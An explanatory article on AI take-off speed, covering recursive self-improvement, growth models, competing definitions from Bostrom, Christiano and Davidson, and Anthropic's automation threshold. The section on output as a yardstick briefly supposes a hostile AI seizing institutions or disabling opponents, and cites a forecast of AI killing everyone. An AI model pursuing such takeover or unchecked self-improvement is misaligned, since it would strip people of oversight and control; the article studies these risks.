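# Take-off speed and the shift from human-paced to machine-paced technological progress

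## What sets the pace of progress

Take-off speed is how quickly technological progress would accelerate once machines do the research that people now do. The take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from modestly influencing the pace of progress to dominating it, though writers set its start and end in different places. Some expect that period to last hours or days, others expect months or years, and others expect no great acceleration. Much of the disagreement is about what limits the speed of research today and which of those limits machines would remove.

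Progress is currently human-paced, meaning that its speed depends on how fast people think, learn and coordinate. A scientist spends two decades or so in education before contributing anything new, then works perhaps 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. People read a few hundred words a minute and write far more slowly. They share their findings through meetings, messages and papers, and larger groups spend more of their time keeping everyone informed. The number of researchers also rises slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that total research effort worldwide grows by under 5% a year, which means it takes at least fourteen years to double. Part of that growth only offsets rising difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that fields from computer hardware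 to drug development have needed substantially more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress.

Machine-paced progress would depend instead on how fast machines compute and run experiments. Training a large AI model takes months, but the finished model can then run in as many copies as the available chips allow, all with the same skills. Each copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, more than four times a human working year, and often works faster than a person as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an engineer at the company who gave its model Claude a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the work would normally have taken two to three days. The company picked this example itself, and the same document says that human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot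 review code as fast as Claude writes it. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole cannot go more than ten times faster, however fast the machines are.

### Faster thinking and more copies

Machines could add to research in two ways that are easily confused. They could work through a single line of thought faster (serial speed), or more copies could work side by side.

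Faster serial thinking directly reduces the time research takes. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how human effort scales in AI-assisted work, a system that thinks 100 times faster than a human researcher could work through a year of step-by-step insights in a few days. Adding more systems without making them faster would not have this effect, according to the paper, because each insight depends on the one before.

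Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run 20 million copies of an AI researcher, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced on average on a benchmark of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) used a similar method for an earlier model, GPT-5, to get 7 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. But both estimates count days of output without accounting for its value. Epoch AI's figure covers only the tasks that models could already do, and Chan and colleagues' figure assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

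Even 20 million capable researchers would speed up research by much less than the increase in headcount. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) gives the basic reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing, unlike a second bakery, which doubles the supply of bread. Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they could not do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can start. A million researchers are also useful only if they can divide the work sensibly and learn from one another's results.

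Economists often summarize all this with one exponent, λ (lambda), so that the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers raised to the power λ. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which λ is 0.55 and the exponent on computing power for experiments is 0.45. With the same computing power, ten times as many researchers make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a thousand times as many make it about 45 times as fast. These exponents are a modelling choice, and Trammell thinks all formulas of this kind are too optimistic because they allow unlimited speed given enough researchers. In Trammell's own model, the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, and raising that limit itself takes research.

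Headcount is also a poor measure of quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar idea in a model of AI research. In the model, greater efficiency acts like population growth, because it supplies more automated labour from the same chips. Greater capability widens the range of research tasks that AI can do. Adding weaker copies can't make up for a task that none of them can do, so the slower of the two kinds of improvement sets the overall pace.

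Extra copies of a model can make substantial progress on some problems. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, Claude agents worked in parallel on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People had chosen the problem, it had a clear numerical score, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the result is evidence against the strict claim that parallel work cannot produce new ideas, at least where a machine can quickly check whether an idea is good.

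### Good's argument and the improvement loop

The idea that machine research might accelerate itself goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers might build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then, for a small extra cost, of the baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, far faster than any before, with "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine. He already described both advantages of machines, expecting electronic components to run about a million times as fast as a neuron and machines to link up so closely that they could act as one, while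 human committees "communicate via the slow medium of speech".

The better-known version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Today the term means AI progress that becomes much faster than before because AI is driving it. The wider term, recursive self-improvement, covers any process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more, with or without people in the loop. One round of it has four steps:

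1. AI systems do research on AI: they write code, run experiments and look for better training methods.
2. The developer builds the results into a successor.
3. The successor goes to work on research in its turn, and it is more capable, faster or cheaper to run than the system before it.
4. The stronger workforce finds further improvements, and the next round begins.

Good's reasoning shows that the loop can exist, but it doesn't show how long each round takes or how much it adds, and take-off speed depends on both. His forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century also proved wrong. Such loops are common in technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, launched in 1959. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including the Xerox engineers who were designing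 the next photocopier. The feedback faded almost at once because copying documents was such a small part of designing copiers. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because, as systems take over more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that produced it.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure how much a round adds to AI resources in terms of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer doubles its chips and also finds algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing power in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year and that training algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grows more than tenfold annually.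 Chan and colleagues use a newer, higher estimate of the algorithmic gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows roughly sixfold a year.

A developer can use effective compute to train a better model or to run more copies of the one it has. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of copies as the quality of the algorithms times the computing power set aside for running models, divided by the computing power one copy needs. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore adds as many AI researchers as doubling the number of chips. Based on the trends of early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of copies at a fixed level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, doubling roughly every two and a half months. Human research effort takes fourteen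 years or more to double.

The two sources of effective compute grow at very different speeds. More chips require factories, power and data centres, which take years to build, whereas a better algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately. Much of the debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, driven only by better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed. But many algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small training run might improve it fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Some of the past gains that researchers credit to algorithms would then not have happened without the growth in chips.

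### How growth feeds on itself

The simplest mathematical picture of the loop is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what each value of the exponent implies. When p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When p is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When p is above 1 the percentage itself keeps rising, and growth is super-exponential.

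Doubling times make the difference easier to see. The equation implies that each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes twelve months:

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to grow 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
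| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 2 | half | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 23 months |

In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about 41 months when p is 1.5 and 24 months when p is 2. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that the curve might describe a long stretch of progress well before some limit applies. The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but a real loop moves in steps, and the length of one step (the generation time) can rule out a singularity.

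The exponent combines two opposing forces. More researchers speed progress up, with the strength λ, and ideas become harder to find as technology advances, with a strength that economists write as β (beta). Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research labour is proportional to A itself, and the algebra gives p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. (The ratio of the two, the returns to software research, is the quantity that researchers try to measure.)

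In one example, Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three areas of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would run at ten times its present speed after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that ten times the researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with duplicated work and waiting for experiments. Chan and colleagues also warn that staff and chips grew together in the years the estimates cover, so some of the apparent return on research may be a return on hardware. Because p is so close to 1, a modest error in either λ or β can change the prediction from progress speeding up to progress slowing down.

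### Time to notice and respond

Speed matters because people do not accelerate along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Institutional procedures also take time. The US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings at least fifteen days ahead, and the one on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. AI could help people respond faster in some areas. In computer security, attack and defence might both speed up, but a vaccine still has to reach people one by one while a virus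 spreads by itself, as Chan and colleagues note. Some developers now discuss slowing AI development so that people and institutions can keep up. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that recursive self-improvement must not go ahead without human oversight.

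## How take-off speed is defined and measured

People who argue about "fast" and "slow" take-off often mean different things by the words. The economist Robin Hanson usually counts as a believer in slow take-off, yet he has argued that AI could make the world economy double within months. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects the competing usages, Hanson disagrees with the fast camp about whether one AI project would outstrip all the others. To compare two forecasts, a reader has to know what each one measures and which points it treats as the start and end of take-off.

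### The singularity as a horizon

The oldest term still in use, the singularity, refers to an event rather than a speed. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied it to the creation of intelligence greater than human, "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had seen fellow novelists struggle to predict what lay beyond that point. They had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but by then their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

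Vinge's singularity starts when superhuman intelligence arrives, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge gave it no end point and no unit for measuring its speed. He expected it to be very fast, with each generation of minds creating the next on a shorter time scale, but he described the world a month or a day afterwards only by analogy with the rise of humankind.

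An economy that doubled every year forever would have no mathematical singularity, since it would never become infinite at a finite date, but it could still change in ways no forecaster could predict. Vinge's horizon also depends partly on forecasters' models, since better models would move it further into the future.

### Clock time from human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the classes that most people still have in mind. The clock starts when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence. It stops at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. The unit is ordinary clock time:

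- a fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days;
- a moderate one lasts months or years;
- a slow one lasts decades or centuries.

The classes are based on how much time people would have to respond. Governments can react over decades but can do almost nothing new in an afternoon. Bostrom also marks a "crossover" between the two end points. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter, explains this as the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

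The start of a take-off is hard to date. AI already exceeds people at some tasks and falls short at others, so there may be no day on which it "reaches human level". Tobias Baumann, one of the writers in the compilation of definitions, therefore proposed tracking the share of economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Baumann also allowed for measures of time other than calendar time. In economic time, a year in which the economy doubles is as long as 23 years of growth at 3%, so a take-off that is fast in calendar time can be slow in economic time.

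### Doublings of world output

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that anyone could check against published statistics. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Christiano adds that in a slow take-off, an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one. To double in four years, output has to grow about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. If output never doubles within a year, neither label fits. The compilation of definitions uses "no takeoff" for the related belief that growth never accelerates to a very high rate, perhaps 30% in a year.

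The test measures the ratio between successive doubling times of output, without reference to AI. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) turns this ratio into a scale. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios of each doubling time to the next are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow.

The standard for a "fast" take-off is demanding compared with past growth. In the data that Davidson uses, the doubling of output that ended around 1500 took 539 years, and the next three took 223, 83 and 33. Each of those three was between two and three times as quick as the one before. No doubling since 1913 has been even twice as quick as its predecessor. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without an earlier doubling in four times as many. It found them only before 3000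 BC, so by this standard the Industrial Revolution was a slow take-off.

### The share of tasks that AI can do

Davidson distinguishes capability take-off from impact take-off, which a growth test combines. Capability take-off is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human abilities. Impact take-off is how quickly their effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. Regulation could delay impact take-off for decades after capability take-off was over.

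For capability, Davidson's main measure starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for all of them. Each of these terms has an exact meaning:

- A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or that the human brain does in a physical job. A plumber's choice of which pipe to open counts, and turning the wrench does not.
- The percentages weight each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020.
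- "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" means that there are enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. If a system could do half of all tasks but the world had computing power for one copy, it would not have automated half of them.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of Davidson's work, gives his model's main estimate of take-off time as about three years. The interval he measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so someone can consistently expect take-off to last ten years on Davidson's measure and a week on Bostrom's.

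Because the measure starts at 20%, it captures change that happens before AI can do everything. Davidson says that quantities like this percentage come from a growth model and are mostly not straightforward to measure. The report therefore also gives the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Another of its measures is the time it takes the combined cognitive output of people and AI to rise from twice what people would produce alone to ten times as much.

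### Years of past progress in one year

Another approach takes the pace of some earlier period as the standard and counts how many years of it fit into a year now. This is the progress multiplier, the current rate of progress divided by the earlier one. It converts easily between phrases that sound very different:

| Past progress | Time it now takes | Multiplier | Time for one year of past progress |
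|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 2 | 6 months |
| 3 years | 1 year | 3 | 4 months |
| 10 years | 4 months | 30 | 12 days |
| 1 year | 1 day | 365 | 1 day |
| 1 year | 1 hour | about 8,800 | 1 hour |

A multiplier describes only the rate of progress, so how long it lasts matters as much as how high it goes. A multiplier of 365 that lasted one day would produce a year's worth of ordinary progress, which the world has absorbed many times, while a multiplier of 30 that lasted four months would produce ten years' worth.

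Short measurement windows also mislead. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, implies a multiplier above 4. But a comment on the analysis quotes Anthropic's finding that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about one point above the earlier trend on the company's capability index. That trend was a straight line rising about 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was roughly a month ahead of the trend, which is within the margin of error.

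The kind of progress a forecaster counts also matters. Suppose that better chips and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and that the stock of chips then stayed fixed. Making three years of overall progress in one year would take six years' worth of progress in algorithms. A forecast of "six times faster" for algorithms and one of "three times faster" for AI as a whole could then be the same forecast.

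### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, makes a multiplier of 2 into a formal threshold. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the company counts AI research as automated in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and this has two conditions:

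1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to the research.
2. The doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or more chips, so that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

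Under the policy, doubling the rate of progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years did at the old pace. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, the doubled rate is about 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice in a few months. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress, and the company clarified it in April after questions from readers. The July revision covered a harder case. Suppose that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace because good ideas had become scarcer, and AI made up the difference. AI would then have doubled progress compared with a world without it, but the observed pace would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, since AI might just keep offsetting the slowdown. The company wants to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes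 that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The threshold is also easy to confuse with a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how far apart the two can be. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because growth in chips supplies part of the total. And if researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding those algorithms, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. So a company could truthfully report that AI makes its researchers several times faster and that its progress has only doubled. (Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.)

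### One trajectory under every definition

In an invented case, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks on 1 January of year 1, and AI research is running at twice its old pace because AI is doing much of it. On 1 July of year 2, AI can do all cognitive tasks. Over the next ten days it makes as much progress as used to take ten years and becomes vastly more capable than all of humanity. It then stops improving for the rest of the year because it lacks better chips.

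World output keeps growing at 3% a year through year 2 because factories take time to build and governments license AI slowly. It then doubles over the eight years from year 3 to year 10, again over the next four years, again over the next two, and once more in year 17.

| Definition | What it gives in this case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's singularity | Superhuman intelligence arrives in July of year 2 | A horizon, with no speed |
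| Bostrom's clock time | Ten days | Fast |
| Davidson's 20% to 100% of tasks | 18 months | Half the time in Davidson's headline forecast |
| Past progress in one year | 11 years in year 2 | A multiplier of 11, with a peak of 365 |
| Anthropic's threshold | Twice the old pace, because of AI | Crossed in year 1 |
| Davidson's 5% to 20% growth | From the start of year 3 to the start of year 15 | 12 years |
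| Christiano's test | A four-year doubling ends in year 14, before the one-year doubling in year 17 | Slow |

In a version of this scenario where only the politics differ, governments keep AI out of most of the economy until the end of year 16. Output grows 3% a year until they give way, then doubles in year 17. Under Christiano's test, the take-off now counts as fast, although the AI is identical and the large jump in its abilities still happened in the same ten days, fifteen years earlier.

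The "slow" result in the first version is misleading too. Christiano expects very powerful AI to transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI exists, so that the world is already used to the former when the latter arrives. In this version, the four-year doubling starts more than eight years after superintelligence, so the test's literal condition is met without the warning it was supposed to indicate.

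### Output as a yardstick

A standing objection to measuring take-off speed by economic output, which Davidson largely accepts, is that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. The point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, matters most for safety. A hostile AI system, or a government with a decisive lead in AI, might reach that point by taking over a few institutions or disabling its opponents, neither of which requires rebuilding the world's factories.

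In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that procedure took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when people got it. Physical bottlenecks also limit output in Davidson's growth model, where unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the amount of equipment and the level of technology are held fixed.

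By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, well before the Industrial Revolution transformed world growth. An observer who followed the leading countries instead of the world total would have had some warning, though, because Britain's population more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, growing much faster than in the centuries before.

Economic output can also seem to jump even when AI has improved steadily. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. While the AI part is tiny, even rapid growth in it hardly changes total output. By the time that growth noticeably raises the total, AI may be close to transforming everything.

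In his reply to that post, Christiano supposes that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. If human output counts as 1, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much as people did. The total therefore rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary human growth is enough to complete the doubling, so the take-off narrowly counts as "slow". If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. The previous four years would have added only about a quarter to the total, so the take-off would count as "fast".

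In this model, whether a take-off counts as fast or slow depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than about threefold a year. Christiano believed AI output was already growing faster than that, but expected the need for human partners and physical capital to slow the transition. The reply gave a 40 to 50% chance of a fast take-off, nearly all of it in cases close to the boundary. In those cases the label is not very informative, because a slightly different growth rate would change it.

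Christiano also suggested a better kind of accounting, which would value AI research at what it will eventually be worth. This would count a breakthrough before it produced any sales, and Christiano thought a fast take-off was fairly unlikely by this measure. However, the method requires knowing the future value of research, and real investors might undervalue a system until it became dangerous.

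Output still has advantages as a measure. Statisticians already track it, and it tends to move with military power and technological progress, whereas the percentage of tasks automated exists mainly inside a model. Davidson reports both kinds of figure and puts more weight on capability. That seems right if the purpose is to leave time to respond, because output is good evidence that the world has already changed but gives poor warning beforehand.

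### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Measuring capability directly raises a different problem, because people who agree on which of two systems is better may not agree on how much better. Ord's example is chess, where the standard rating, Elo, is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. On that measure, a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning, and each 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so writers often describe their progress as linear, but on the underlying measure it is exponential. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year increases its odds against a fixed opponent by 33% a year.

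The choice of scale also changes the growth equation. If chess strength A follows dA/dt = kA, with a growth exponent of 1, then its logarithm B follows dB/dt = k, with an exponent of 0, even though both describe the same chess performance. A claim that AI progress is "exponential", or has become faster than exponential, therefore means little unless we know the scale.

The choice of scale can also change a multiplier. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points one year and 100 the next. Its progress has doubled in Elo but more than tripled in strength, since a program that began at a strength of 100 would gain 33 in the first year and 104 in the second. If it had gained 50 points in both years, its progress in strength would still have appeared to accelerate by a third. Anthropic's policy avoids this ambiguity by stating that doubling a baseline rate of ninefold growth a year gives 81-fold growth,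 as it would on a logarithmic scale, and not 18-fold.

Counting in years of past progress removes part of the problem. If the old trend would have taken two years to reach a certain level of play, that is true whether the level is expressed as an Elo rating or a strength. But once a system passes every level that the old trend actually reached, one has to extrapolate the trend, and a straight line in Elo soon diverges from a straight line in strength. Different tests can also rank systems differently, which converting between scales cannot fix.

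Some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If it fails in 10% of hours, that time is about ten hours. At 1% it is a hundred hours, and at 0.1% a thousand. The share of hours without failure rises only from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, yet the average time grows tenfold at each step and becomes infinite at perfect reliability. Ord points out that one of the most popular measures of AI progress, the time horizon, behaves somewhat like this. It is published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

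## The case for a take-off in hours or days

The fastest forecasts start from the idea that researchers who run on computers will work faster as the computers get faster. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, turned this into a mathematical model in 1985. Later writers added arguments about better algorithms, human evolution and idle hardware, and some concluded that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or less.

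### Researchers who run on the computers they improve

Ord gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI systems then take over the work, starting at the same pace. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

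| Doubling | Researchers' speed when it starts | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months |
| 6th | 32 | 23 days |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours |
| 15th | 16,384 | 64 minutes |

The tenth doubling and all later ones together take less than three days. The researchers don't have to become any cleverer, and each doubling still takes two years of their own working time. This pattern corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the growth equation.

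But thinking is only part of the work. During the fifteenth doubling, the researchers would have 64 minutes to design a faster chip, manufacture it and move onto it. The model also assumes that each doubling takes the same effort as the last, but Ord notes that chip progress has needed more and more labour and capital.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used slower figures and included money. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and that the halving time shrinks as machines enlarge that community:

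dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community relative to the human one, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI, and A is set to match the four-year halving. More machines make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more machines. If each year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years.

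Solomonoff used the middle case for his forecast and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He compared the result to a single year that brought relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and large computers. But the halving time in his equations is four years divided by c, so a hundredfold community would still need about two weeks for each halving. A halving time of three and a half hours would require the community to grow 10,000-fold, which he did not predict. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. He also warned that costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies, such as the transistor, had arrived in time.

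In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how far such assumptions could weaken before the singularity disappeared. He began with a model in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, but called this "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. In a weaker version, the power of each computer and the number of computers each grow only in proportion to the world's knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and the model still reaches infinity at a finite date. If total computing power is only proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential and there is no singularity.

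Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, generalised the result. Any growth exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, but the closer the exponent is to 1, the later the singularity comes. An exponent of 2 puts it one unit of time away, 1.1 puts it ten units away, and 1.01 a hundred. (One unit is the time in which growth at the starting rate would multiply the quantity by about 2.7.) Moravec himself did not believe in overnight change, and Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) lists Moravec's book *Robot* under "soft" take-offs, which last years.

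### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's case for a very fast take-off centres on the return on reinvested intelligence, which is how much further improvement each gain makes possible when an AI uses its intelligence to improve itself. The case does not depend on faster chips. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) works through a series like Solomonoff's, in which computing speed doubles after 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and becomes infinite after 36 months in total, but he doubts that it is very important in practice. He expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, just as humans did not come to dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons.

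He illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the pile had reached 1.0006 with the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each cycle would have multiplied the neutrons by the same amount, but the shorter cycles would have made growth over a thousand times faster.

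Self-improvement would likewise die out if each gain triggered less than one further gain of the same size. At slightly more than one, AI might grow as the world economy does, steadily and at a pace people can follow. Yudkowsky expects a figure well above one, with short cycles. (He offers the reactor as an illustration only and says that no argument by analogy is intended.)

His main evidence for high returns is human evolution. If intelligence became drastically harder to improve as it rose, each step towards modern humans should have taken much longer than the one before. By his dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. Brain size also suggests high returns. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, more efficient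 neural wiring would have let the brain shrink. Instead it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which is still a modest increase in hardware for such a large difference in ability.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without itself improving as a process, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would become a better designer with each round. People have never been able to do this. Farming, science and computers all increased what human brains could achieve, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge the brains or speed up their neurons. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to start improving rapidly, with little in between.

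The fossil record supports only part of this argument. Competition among human ancestors probably came to depend more on intelligence, so the later gains may have come quickly because selection for it was stronger. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that returns did not diminish sharply. He also lists apparent counterexamples. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in Elo rating, though steady Elo gains are exponential gains in strength. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet he suspects that many fields advance no faster than they used to. Even if evolution shows that each gain makes a larger one possible, it does not show how long an AI would need for one cycle of improvement.

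He bases his case for short cycles on an argument about investment. A 1.001-fold return every hour, if reinvested each time, compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, far more than an investment that returns 100-fold in a year. An AI would therefore rewrite its code or rent more computers long before it waited for a new chip factory. This works only while the supply of hourly improvements lasts, and he agrees that code changes eventually hit a ceiling. But he expects the AI to be clever enough by then to find fast routes to new physical technology.

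Eliezer Yudkowsky has never committed to a take-off in hours. During his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he summarized his view as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In 2013 he wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds".

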